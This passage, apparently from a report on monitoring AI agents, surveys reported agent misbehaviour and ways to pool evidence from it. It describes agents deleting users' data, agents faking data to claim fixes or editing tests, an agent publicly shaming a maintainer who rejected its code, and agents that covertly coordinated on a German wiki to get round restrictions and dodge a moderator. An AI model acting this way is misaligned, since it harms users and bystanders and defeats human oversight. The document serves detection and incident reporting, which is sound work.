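In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched X, formerly Twitter, for such screenshots. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted behavior that was only covert or only misaligned, so an agent that openly deleted the wrong files would count.

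The search covered October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain either a word associated with scheming or an expression of shock or fear, and include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. Three further steps reduced the results to 698 incidents.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Search X for matching posts | 3,391,950 posts |
| Remove clearly unrelated posts with a cheap model | 183,420 posts |
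| Have Claude Opus 4.6 score the evidence from 0 to 9, and keep scores of 5 or more | 895 posts |
| Merge posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

The researchers told Claude to assume an ordinary error when in doubt and to give any post without a transcript a score of 0. A score of 5 meant the post had clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than ordinary ones, although the evidence could be partial or the behavior minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5 and only 30 scored 7 or more.

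Merging kept one famous case, which accounted for 112 of the 895 posts, from dominating the count. In that case, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for operating agents, deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring commands to stop.

The merging software also combined six posts about Claude deleting data. The researchers read them and found six separate accidents, which happened to different users between December and March. One user lost a mobile app's directory and another a Downloads folder. Public posts can therefore bring together accidents that would look isolated to each operator, but a screenshot rarely shows enough of the session to tell whether the accidents had a common cause.

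To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Claude's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, the highest of the nine models tested. The result is encouraging, but the researchers picked the posts to include examples of each behavior and used the same posts to choose the best model. The test doesn't show what share of the 698 incidents were real or how many real ones the filters removed.

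Some of the reported damage was severe. Claude Code destroyed a company's live system, including a database with two and a half years of student submissions. A user asked Google's Antigravity coding tool to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the user's D: drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution that misunderstanding could explain such cases just as well as scheming. The cause matters less to someone looking for misbehavior, because nobody wanted the deletions.

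Users also sometimes exposed concealed failures. One coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a dashboard and made up data to make the fix appear to work. But users don't post complaints about false reports they still believe.

### Why the number of reports grew

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Growing public discussion of AI problems therefore can't explain the whole increase.

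However, the number of incidents that reach X depends on more than the agents' behavior:

reported incidents = sessions × misbehavior rate × share of cases users notice × share of those they post with evidence

If people ran twice as many agent sessions in the last month and posted evidence for 2.5 times the share of cases they noticed, reports would rise fivefold even if agents misbehaved at the same rate. Both increases are plausible. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released more capable models for agents during the study. The comparison with other posts doesn't rule out this explanation, because the number of people using agents could have grown much faster than the number of general complaints about AI.

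The study also cannot give the total number of incidents. The 698 reports would represent about 7,000 real cases if users posted one in ten, or about 700,000 if they posted one in 1,000. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect substantial underreporting, partly because professional developers may have to keep their transcripts confidential.

### Open-weight models in the X data

The researchers asked Claude to record any model that a post named, but their paper doesn't divide the 698 incidents into open-weight and closed models. It describes 26 incidents as examples of particular behaviors. Thirteen of those descriptions name a closed model or a product built on one, 12 don't identify the model, and one names Moonshot's open-weight Kimi. In that case, an agent failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours.

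The researchers chose these examples to illustrate behaviors, so the examples can't show how common open-weight models are among the 698. Even the Kimi agent may have run on Moonshot's servers. Several of the unidentified cases mention only OpenClaw, which can run agents on models from different developers.

Evidence from a local model is also harder to authenticate. A shared chatbot conversation is hosted on the provider's website, and the researchers consider such links impossible to fake. Someone who runs a model locally can usually offer only a screenshot or a file, both of which can be altered.

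### Thousands of messages on a German wiki

In late August 2026, the Nightingale collective, a small group of independent researchers, searched the web for unauthorized agent activity. They used Moonshot's Kimi K3 to suggest kinds of sites to check, and found that agents had turned DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, into a message board. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the researchers suspected that agents had made about 17,000 of the wiki's edits. Suspected agent posts on other sites brought the total to about 18,000.

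The agents were working on timed tasks that required looking up facts online. They used the wiki to exchange answers, ways around OpenAI's restrictions and methods of hiding their activity. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents post test edits on another wiki |
| May 24 | Agents begin posting links on DseWiki |
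| June 2 | A moderator notices the posts and cleans them up as spam |
| June 16 | A week of about 13,000 edits begins |
| June 19 | Agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages alphabetically and make backups with names starting with "ZZZ" |
| June 22 | Activity stops |
| July 1–2 | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |

The moderator noticed the agents nine days after they arrived, but their posts looked like ordinary spam to someone looking after an old wiki. Almost three months later, the researchers understood the posts because they were looking for agents and could compare thousands of messages.

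By then, a provider with a 30-day storage limit would have deleted customers' transcripts from May. The wiki's revision history still held the agents' posts, and the researchers used it to reconstruct pages that the moderator had deleted.

The posts did not include the agents' private reasoning or everything they had done elsewhere. The researchers also could not calculate how often this behavior happened. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents used 3,700 names, but an agent could use several names or share one with other agents. Only OpenAI could know how many sessions worked on the same tasks without posting.

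### How the researchers traced the agents to OpenAI

The researchers inferred that agents had written the messages from how fast the edits were made and how technical the messages were. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, eSecurity Planet and SiliconANGLE describe several other clues that were needed to identify the company. The last column lists other explanations that the evidence alone could not rule out.

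| Clue | Why it pointed to OpenAI | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About half the users had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" | Agents may pick names that match what they know about their operator | Anyone can choose such a name |
| 98.5% of suspected agent edits on DseWiki came from Microsoft Azure addresses | OpenAI sometimes uses Azure | So do many other companies |
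| Related traffic came from ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's service for fetching web pages | OpenAI's systems were reading the same pages | A ChatGPT user can cause the service to fetch a page |
| Addresses on OpenAI's own network first appeared on June 21, browsing as a person would, and editing stopped the next day | Staff may have found the activity and shut it down | The timing could be a coincidence |

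The visits from OpenAI's network are the strongest evidence, because an impostor could rent Azure servers and invent names but could not easily send traffic from that network. The July edits complicate the timeline, because whatever stopped the agents in June did not stop all of them permanently. Together, the clues made OpenAI by far the most likely source, but this remained an educated guess until the company confirmed it.

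### When OpenAI knew and when the public learned

The visits suggest that someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki by June 21. Citing two people familiar with the matter, Seetharaman and Satter reported on September 4 that company officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". Both accounts can be true if the employees who visited the wiki in June did not immediately tell the officials.

The public learned about the wiki from that article and the researchers' report, about 11 weeks after the first visits. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day and agreed that more transparency was needed (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Nolan notes that the company did not say when it had found out (*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026). The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the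 wiki, but would not say when.

Members of Congress had already been asking about similar incidents. In a follow-up letter, Representative Greg Casar complained that OpenAI's earlier reply had mentioned "training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" only in a footnote, without describing or counting them. On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI when it had learned that agents were using other sites to coordinate. He cited the researchers' inference that OpenAI knew about the German wiki by June.

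Four people also told Seetharaman and Satter that attempts to widen OpenAI's internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged the investigation. A wiki's revision history made it impossible to keep the incident private, but outsiders can't use it to settle that dispute.

### Volunteers search for the same fingerprints

The Nightingale researchers published their data, and others used it to look for more sites. Within hours, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the data to an AI agent and told it to search for the unusual names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that includes Wiedermann-Möller, traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

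Most of these finds were just a handful of posts, and many had no independent confirmation. The volunteers could read the messages but not connect most of the sites to any company. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made close to 30 edits to a wiki for a high school chemistry class between May and July. Agents also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

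Searching for known phrases is an efficient way to find more agents from the same group. It works poorly for other agents, because one from another company, or one running on an open-weight model, might use different names and never repeat those phrases. Finding mostly OpenAI-style messages therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI's agents behave worse than others.

A website's owner can look for traces that visitors can't see. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites for agents, focusing on those operated by OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports the results, published on October 5. The foundation found edits in testing areas and a few changes to a citation tool's settings, which it considers potentially malicious. It also found millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one service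 in May.

The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. It said only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents, and stressed how much effort the investigation took. A volunteer who maintains one small wiki would have even less chance of finding out who sent them. The foundation wants AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

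Some misbehavior harms a particular person who had no part in setting up the agent. In February 2026, an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post that shamed him by name and accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Shambaugh described the attack on his own blog. The incident scored 8 out of 9 in the X study, the highest score of any incident.

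According to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, the agent ran on OpenClaw. OpenClaw handles the agent's tools and schedule, while the owner selects the model that generates the text. Their account does not name the model, and nobody could identify it from the rejected change or the blog post. Shambaugh could therefore document what the agent had done but could not tell a developer that its model was at fault.

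The agent's owner later shared its standing instructions, which did not explicitly direct it to behave this way. The researchers concluded that the agent had probably acted against its owner's intentions, not because of malicious prompting. That is a reasonable reading, but it depends on what the owner was willing to share, and standing instructions are only part of a transcript. They would not include a later message in which the owner suggested the post, and an owner could edit them before sharing.

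The full transcript could resolve this, but whether any company would have it depends on the owner's setup. If the agent used one provider's model throughout, that provider would have received nearly all of the session and could have searched for other agents that retaliated after a rejection. If the owner switched between providers, each might have only part of it. If the owner ran an open-weight model on their machine, no company would have the transcript.

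In a similar case, an AI agent published a complaint about its treatment after Wikipedia's editors banned it. Gizmodo reports that the agent's operator later admitted he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. Without seeing an operator's messages to an agent, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the operator requested a post or the agent decided to write it.

### Detecting a person behind an agent

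The timing of posts can sometimes help distinguish an agent left alone from one that a person keeps prompting. OpenClaw wakes its agents at regular intervals, so an agent left alone tends to post on a steady schedule, while a prompted one posts irregularly. Li (2026) measured this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over 14 days.

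Li calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 29, 30 and 31 minutes give a value of about 0.03, while gaps of 2 minutes, 5 minutes and 4 hours give a value above 1. Li classified the 15.3% of active agents below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1 as influenced by people. The remaining 30% or so fell in between. Li concluded that people were behind most of the viral posts in which agents seemed to become conscious or declare hostility toward humanity.

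The method works from public timestamps alone, whatever model an agent uses. But it needs a series of posts, so it could not determine from a single blog post whether someone had told the agent to attack Shambaugh. A regular schedule also doesn't show what the owner originally asked for or which model the agent uses.

### Public traces of open-weight agents

If the agents on DseWiki had used an open-weight model on someone's own servers, the researchers could have found the messages the same way but would have had more trouble explaining them. The network addresses might have led to a cloud company or a home internet provider, which would not normally identify its customer to a stranger. The model's developer might have had no record of the sessions and no way to stop them. The developer's staff might not have visited, and there might have been no company able to confirm where the agents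 came from.

The names the agents gave themselves would not establish which model wrote the posts, since a model can misidentify itself, as the Kimi agent did when it posed as Claude Opus. If researchers suspected a particular open-weight model, they could give it similar tasks and see whether it also tried to leave messages on public sites. If it did, that would show the model was capable of the behavior, but not that it had written the original posts.

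Most of an agent's work leaves no public trace. If an agent deletes a directory on an operator's machine, the loss becomes public only if someone complains. The skipped refund test might be an exception if the invoice program is open source, because the project's public history would record the edit to the test file. Anyone could then find the change, but without the transcript they might not know that an agent made it or that the programmer never asked for it.

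## Ways to pool evidence from locally run agents

Operators of open-weight agents could share evidence without publishing whole sessions. Their software could send automatic reports, or a privacy-protecting system could add up results from many machines without revealing any one operator's. Operators could also report incidents or share tests that reproduce a fault, and hosting companies could publish what they find in their customers' sessions. Some of these methods have long been used in ordinary software, where they have mainly exposed crashes.

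### Crash reports from a billion computers

Microsoft began collecting crash reports from its users' computers in 1999 through Windows Error Reporting. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Hunt, Glerum and colleagues, 2009) reviews the system's first ten years, by the end of which about a billion computers had the software.

When a program crashes, Windows makes a short label from the program's name, the component that failed and where in its code the failure occurred. It then asks the user for permission to report the crash, and the default answer is no. Most reports contain only the label, which adds one to a count on Microsoft's servers. If the developers need more information about a crash, the system asks the next computers that report it for an excerpt of the program's memory, and later for all of the memory or for related files.

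The pooled counts revealed causes that data from a single computer could not. The journal version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large* describes a group of crashes in a part of Windows that records system events. Of the computers that crashed, 96% had the same third-party driver, a far higher share than among all computers. The driver's maker then found a bug in it that was corrupting memory. The same kind of comparison could link agents' deletions to low disk space.

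Automatic reports were also more useful than complaints. Microsoft's developers were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to fix a bug reported by the system as one reported by a person, because the system recorded the program's internal state, while people described only the symptoms. Users had a reason to agree to send reports, since 47% of those about crashes in the core of Windows led to an update or a workaround.

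The grouping was far from perfect. In a test version of Office 2010, up to 37% of reports may have been separated from others they belonged with. Among 2008 crashes in the core of Windows, up to 14% may have been grouped with crashes caused by a different bug. Report counts could also be misleading, since one infected computer sent 27,000 reports.

### How many people opt in

The developers of the programming language Go collect much less. They first planned to gather usage statistics by default, but many users objected. *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry* (Cox, 2023) explains the switch to asking for consent before collecting telemetry, which is data that a program sends its developers about how it is running.

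Go's tools count selected events on the user's own machine and, if the user has agreed, upload some of the counts about once a week. According to Go's documentation, the developers must propose each new count publicly before collecting it, and anyone can see the uploaded data. When a tool reaches a state that should be impossible, it can also record which of its own functions were running, without including anything from the user's files.

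Only about 100 users enabled telemetry uploading after the first release in October 2023, according to The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond* (2024). The Go team then added a prompt to a popular code editor. By the time the prompt had reached 5% of that editor's Go users, about 1,800 people were taking part each week. The sample was also skewed, because the first volunteers sent almost no data from Windows and the prompt later brought in too many users of that one editor.

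Cox calculated that 16,000 reports a week would measure a percentage to within one point, at 99% confidence. That is too coarse to measure a behavior that occurs once per million sessions. But a single report can be enough to find a bug if it shows where the bug is. Even with a small sample, the Go team found many bugs that users would probably never have reported, such as slightly wrong suggestions as they typed code.

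Cox hoped that 10% of users would opt in and would have been thrilled with 20%, but had heard of rates as low as a few percent. In the earlier example, 10,000 operators run 10 million sessions, ten of which contain an unwanted deletion. If 10% of operators sent reports and the judge on each machine had a recall of 0.8, the chance of at least one correct report would be 57%. It would be 83% if 20% took part and about 8% if 1% did.

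### Why misbehavior is harder to report than a crash

The operating system detects when a program crashes, but an agent that deletes the wrong directory or skips a failing test keeps running normally. Something on the operator's machine would have to read the transcript and recognize the problem before any software could report it. That could be a model judge, possibly an open-weight one.

Misbehavior also lacks a natural label. Two crashes at the same position in a program probably share a cause, but two agents can delete files for the same reason with different commands, in different projects, after different instructions. One judge might describe a deletion as "deleted research data" and another might describe the same deletion as "freed disk space". A fixed list of labels would make the reports comparable, but behavior nobody anticipated would end up under "other".

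Agent transcripts are also more sensitive. Go can publish the names of its own functions because they are the same for everyone. An agent's transcript contains the operator's files and instructions and information about its customers, so operators have much more to lose by sharing it.

Microsoft's method of asking for more data only when needed could still work for agents. The first report might contain the exact model file, the agent software's version, a label such as "deleted files outside the project", and a few conditions such as low disk space. If several machines sent the same combination, the collector could ask their operators for a redacted excerpt. The collector could also limit false alarms by ignoring most reports until a pattern appeared, although it could easily miss a single real report. With 10% of operators taking part and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would receive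 about 1,000 false reports and, on average, fewer than one real one.

An operator might agree to send reports in return for warnings about faults in the model they use. The collector's requests would need limits, or it could obtain private code by asking for more detail. The collector would also need to limit how much one machine could affect the totals, because a competitor could invent thousands of reports.

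### What two agent programs collect now

OpenClaw, the open-source program that ran the agent in the matplotlib case, collects almost nothing about what agents do. According to OpenClaw's *Usage telemetry and update checks*, the program checks once a day for a newer version, sending its current version, the operating system and the type of processor. OpenClaw also stores an approximate location with each check for three months.

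Operators can also opt in to reporting which messaging services, model providers and plugins they have set up, and how many sessions they started in the past 24 hours. OpenClaw never collects prompts, messages, file paths or model names, and it cannot link reports from the same machine.

The session counts could help estimate how much people use agents, but they come only from volunteers and don't show how many sessions used a particular model.

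Docker Agent, a program from the software company Docker for running agents, collects more and does so by default. Docker's *Telemetry* lists the type of model, the name of each tool the agent calls, whether the call succeeded, and each session's length and number of errors. Docker does not collect transcripts as such, but warns that it can receive prompts and file paths if the user types them as part of a command. Error messages can also contain private information.

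Even these records would probably miss the misbehavior in the examples. The tool call succeeds both when an agent deletes a directory and when the programmer's agent edits the refund test, and the next test run after that edit has fewer errors. Docker could learn from its data that a model's tool calls had started to fail more often, which might be a sign of trouble, but not whether the user wanted a successful action.

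### How differential privacy works

Operators might share more if nobody could learn anything about an individual machine. Differential privacy offers a mathematical version of this guarantee by adding random noise to results, so that any given result is almost as likely with or without any one record. A record can be one session or everything from one operator, depending on the design.

Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ by one record, M the process that produces the published result, and E any set of possible results. The process satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

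Pr[M(D) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in E] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The other number, δ, allows for a chance that the limit set by ε fails, and designers usually make δ tiny.

Suppose each operator's machine reports whether its agent deleted files without permission that month. The system adds up the reports and publishes the total with random noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one machine can make any published result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely.

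The published total would be above 0.5 about 30% of the time if no machine had a deletion, and about 70% of the time if one did. The second probability is 2.3 times the first, which is within the limit. A reader who sees a total of 0.8 can't tell whether a deletion happened, which protects the operator but also hides a behavior that occurred once.

The noise matters much less if ten machines had deletions. The published total would be between 7 and 13 about 95% of the time, whether 10,000 operators took part or 10 million. So a search can still find ten cases among millions of sessions under differential privacy, as long as somebody has asked about the right behavior.

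The judge's mistakes are a bigger problem. If each of the 10,000 machines runs 1,000 sessions a month, and its judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, about 6,300 machines will report a deletion that never happened. That number would vary by about 50 from month to month by chance alone, so ten real cases would not stand out. A reviewer with ordinary records could open the flagged sessions and dismiss the false ones, but private totals don't give anyone access to the sessions.

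### Why new categories need more cases

With a fixed question, a system can detect only the misbehavior that the question's author expected. To find new kinds, the system could let a model name the categories, but publishing a category that contains only one session could reveal what happened in that session. Systems with differential privacy therefore release a new category only when its count, after noise is added, is above a threshold.

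In a system from Google, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, set the threshold at

τ = 1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal random value exceeds with probability δ. If σ is 5 (an ε of roughly 1) and δ is one in a million, the threshold is about 24.8.

| Sessions in the category | Chance that the system publishes it |
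|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 0.16% |
| 25 | 52% |
| 40 | 99.9% |

Ten deletions would almost certainly stay hidden, even if every operator took part and the model described all ten in the same words. They would be easy to see in the count with a fixed question if the judge made no mistakes.

SHIP reduces this problem by having a model suggest further categories from its general knowledge, without using the private data, so the list can include a category with too few cases to pass the threshold. The system starts from questions that analysts want to answer. On factual questions about WildChat, it was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method. It still had trouble with long conversations that kept changing topic, and many agent sessions are longer than those.

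### Google's secure-hardware system

Google already uses differential privacy to study how people use an AI feature on their phones. Its Recorder app transcribes speech, and the company wanted to know whether people were recording meetings, reminders or something else. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes how Google learns this without letting its staff read the transcripts.

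The system relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that keep data encrypted in memory and can prove which program they are running. The process has five steps:

1. The phone checks a public log to confirm that the key-management software is a published version, and so is the policy that lists the programs allowed to process the data.
2. The phone encrypts a transcript, attaches the policy and uploads both.
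3. Inside the protected hardware, the key-management software gives the decryption key only to a program on the list.
4. A small open-weight model, Gemma 3 4B, reads each transcript and assigns it a topic.
5. Another program adds up the topics, applies noise and releases the totals.

Google's analysts see only the totals. Outsiders can inspect the published code and confirm that the hardware is running it. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) reports that the transcripts come from users who turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone", and that the published example used an ε of 1.

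This is close to what operators of local agents would need. The model inside the hardware could check whether an agent did anything its user had not requested, and the system could release a total for each version of the agent's model. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest a similar use, in which a model grades the summaries that Recorder writes on the phone. Changing what the model checks for does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the noise protects each person regardless.

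Detecting agent misbehavior would be much harder than sorting recordings by topic. A model with four billion parameters may miss a one-line edit to a test in a long session. Google was working on support for graphics processors and models with more than 20 billion parameters, which should help.

Old uploads would also be of little use for answering better questions that came up later. The system limits how many times each upload can contribute to a result (once, in the example policy), and the decryption keys eventually expire. Anthropic could rescan its archive after discovering a gap in the first scan, but a system like this would usually need new sessions.

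How well the system protects an operator depends on how it counts uploads. Google's 2025 version treats each upload as a separate record, so if an operator uploaded 1,000 sessions separately, the basic guarantee would cover each session but not the operator's whole history. Google planned to let the system combine one person's uploads over a period such as a week.

Secure hardware also has weaknesses. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the size of encrypted files, the timing of programs and their memory use might still reveal information. Users must also trust the hardware's manufacturer not to collude with the service's operator. The hardware can prove what happened to an upload, but not that the session in it was real.

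*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a newer Google design that adds up values while they are still encrypted. Individual data would stay secret even if someone broke into the protected hardware. Google is using it to measure how well the classifiers work in SafetyCore, an Android service that checks for unwanted content on the phone. If operators used this design for agents, the judge would have to run on their own machines, because the server could no longer read individual transcripts.

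Google had a phone app, a central service and many users who had already agreed to help. For operators of open-weight agents, someone would first have to build and pay for such a service. The developer of a popular agent program or a site such as Hugging Face could do it. Operators would risk little by taking part, but they would have little immediate reason to, since they could not use the system to find out what had gone wrong on their own machines.

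### Urania's loss of detail

*Urania*, another Google system, is designed to preserve more of the exploration that Clio allows. It groups conversations by similarity, adds noise to the centers and sizes of the groups, and chooses keywords for each group from a prepared list of about 200. A model then writes each group's description from the keywords, without seeing any conversation.

Google's researchers tested it on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its topics with those from a simplified copy of Clio. Each total in the table is the sum of the ε values for all the steps.

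| Total ε | Share of the Clio copy's topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| No noise | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest privacy setting to about 300 at the strictest. Even the strictest setting offers much weaker formal protection than the ε of 1 in the Recorder example. Counting answers to a fixed question needs far less noise than discovering thousands of topics.

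Losing topics didn't make the remaining summaries worse. A model that compared the two systems' summaries preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, though it gave both an average below 1.4 on a separate scale from 1 to 5. But the remaining summaries mostly covered common topics, and finding rare misbehavior depends on the topics that were lost.

Urania can also describe something that never happened. If noise makes an empty group look large enough to publish, Urania gives the group random keywords. Annamalai and colleagues found that it sometimes named a disease that no conversation in the group had mentioned. These errors helped defeat their attack, because the attacker could not trust the result. In a search for misbehavior, the same kind of error could lead a developer to look for a fault that did not exist.

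### What an incident report should contain

A person who notices harm can report it without new software, but a short description often leaves the cause unclear. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that investigators consider three sources of failure: how developers built the system, the circumstances in which the agent was working, and the agent's errors in understanding or carrying out the task.

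All three could contribute to one deletion. Training might have rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any means, the disk might have been nearly full, and the agent might have mistaken the only copy of an experiment for temporary files. An investigator would need the agent's activity log to check the last two. To check the first, they would need information about how the developer trained the model, and probably access to the model itself. Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to have details of the agent's tools, since a tool might hide an error message or give the agent more access than the task requires.

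They recommend including some of this in every report and having developers and operators keep the rest in case an investigator asks for it. That suits sensitive records, because an operator could submit a short report and keep the full transcript. One company often has both the log and the training records for a provider's model. When an operator runs an open-weight model locally, the operator has the log and the weights, but only the developer knows how it trained the model, so an investigator would need both to cooperate.

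Public databases of AI incidents accept voluntary reports, but these usually lack sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning. Wei and Heim (2026) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that most of the leading contributors to one such database come from civil society. They argue that these databases need more support from industry and government to become useful for learning about safety.

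### Who should receive reports

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine industries where accidents can be serious, and found that systems meant for learning from mistakes work differently from those meant for punishment. An operator may not report that an agent leaked customers' data if the report goes straight to an agency that can impose a fine.

US aviation separates incident reporting from regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but NASA runs a voluntary reporting system on its behalf. NASA cannot punish airlines, can keep reporters anonymous, and can offer them some legal protection. An organization that neither regulates operators nor sells models could collect reports about agents in a similar way. It could also accept reports of near misses, such as an agent that tried to delete a directory but lacked permission.

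High reporting rates are possible. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported to the authorities. Pilots and airport workers can report them in several ways, and one report sometimes supplies details missing from another. If operators reported deletions at that rate, a collector would almost certainly hear about at least one of the ten in the example. However, some agent misbehavior, such as skipping a test, is easier to miss than a bird strike.

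Wei and Heim suggest separate channels for people who see different parts of the problem. For agents, those people might be the operator, the maker of the agent software, the hosting company and the victim. Scott Shambaugh, for example, could report the blog post that attacked him, while the agent's owner could supply the transcript. Someone would have to connect the two reports, which would be harder if they were anonymous. Anonymous reports would also be easier to fake.

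### Reporting a fault instead of a session

Operators can sometimes report a flaw instead of sharing the session. Wei and Heim distinguish an incident from a flaw, which is a condition that could lead to an incident. In software security, people who find a flaw commonly tell the developer privately and allow time for a fix before publishing it, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

Suppose an operator replays a deletion and finds that the model deletes the largest directory in 60 of 200 attempts when the disk is full. The operator can build an artificial project that triggers the same behavior and send it to the developer with the exact model version. This report contains no private files, and the developer can check it without trusting the sender. The report would also help everyone else who runs the same weights, including people whose agents have not yet deleted anything.

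This works only when the operator has noticed the problem and can reproduce it. Publishing the test could also show an attacker how to make agents delete files. The developer of a closed model can fix the fault on its servers before publication, but many operators running downloaded weights will learn of the fault only from the publication, so a long period of secrecy would leave them unprotected.

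Someone who finds an agent misbehaving may not know whom to tell. Wei and Heim report that some model developers have no channel for reports of harm, and that existing forms do not always include a question about what happened. If the faulty model is a modified copy, the person may contact the copy's publisher when the fault came from the original model. A shared collection point could pass the report to both the publisher and the original developer.

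### Reporting duties in the EU and the United States

As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with incident reporting requirements specifically for general-purpose AI: the EU, California, China and South Korea. The United States had no federal requirement.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to track and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report certain incidents to the state, and it creates a way for the public to report them too. Both requirements apply whether or not the weights are open, but neither covers developers of smaller models.

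The most common kinds of misbehavior would probably fall outside these reporting rules as well. SB 53, for example, covers a loss of control over a model when it causes death or injury, so a deleted experiment or a false report about a refund test would not qualify. The Chinese rule that Wei and Heim describe requires companies to give users a way to report problems, but the companies only have to report illegal content to the government. This limit matters because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models.

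None of this lets a developer see sessions on other people's machines. If Moonshot learns of a serious incident from an operator, a victim or its own service, it can report what it knows and try to reproduce the fault, but it cannot report how many times the same thing has happened with downloaded copies.

### What hosting companies could publish

Hosting companies know how many sessions they handle, so they could provide the rates that incident reports lack. A useful monthly report would name the exact version of each model and give the number of agent sessions, the number searched, the number of confirmed cases of each behavior, and the recall of the judge used to find them.

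Suppose a host searches four million sessions with a judge whose recall is 0.8 and confirms 12 unwanted deletions. The best estimate of the rate is 12 / (4 million × 0.8), or 3.75 per million sessions. The host could publish this estimate without releasing any transcripts. If disk space was low in ten of the 12 cases, it could publish that as well, but it should withhold details that would identify a customer. Several hosts could combine their counts if they used the same definitions.

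The figures would leave out operators who run models themselves and customers whose contracts forbid such searches. The operators could still test their own copies for any fault the host found.

A host might publish such figures to attract customers who want reliable agents. But a careful host would find more problems than one that never looked, which could discourage it from publishing. A host could also make its figures look better by leaving out its most profitable model or using a judge with poor recall. Outside auditors could check the method on sessions with planted misbehavior, even without access to customers' records.

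### The channels compared

The table includes published sessions alongside the other channels.

| Channel | What leaves the machine | Who receives it | What it could detect | Why take part | Main way to abuse it | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in software reports | Labels and counts, then excerpts with permission | Maker of the agent software | Behavior that a local judge recognizes | Warnings and fixes | Collecting too much; inventing reports | Widely for crashes; OpenClaw and Docker Agent collect usage data |
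| Private aggregation | Encrypted sessions or scores | Analysts, who see only noisy totals | Known behavior with enough cases | Strong privacy | Uploading invented sessions | By Google, for phone features |
| Incident reports | A description, with logs on request | A database, agency or developer | Harm that somebody notices | Help finding the cause; sometimes a legal duty | False accusations | Yes, usually without transcripts |
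| Flaw reports | A test that others can repeat | The developer, then the public | Faults that the finder can reproduce | A correction | Using the test to attack others | Routinely in software security |
| Published sessions | A full or redacted transcript | Anyone | Anything visible in the text | Helping research or training | Editing transcripts | Yes, mostly with closed models |
| Hosts' findings | Nothing beyond what the host already receives | The host, then the public | Rare behavior across customers | Attracting customers | Leaving out bad results | Public figures cover token volumes |

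The channels work best together. A host or an operator might discover a fault, others could confirm it from a flaw report, and automatic reports could then show how often it happens. Private aggregation would be most useful at that last stage, when someone already knows what to ask.

### From a finding to a fix

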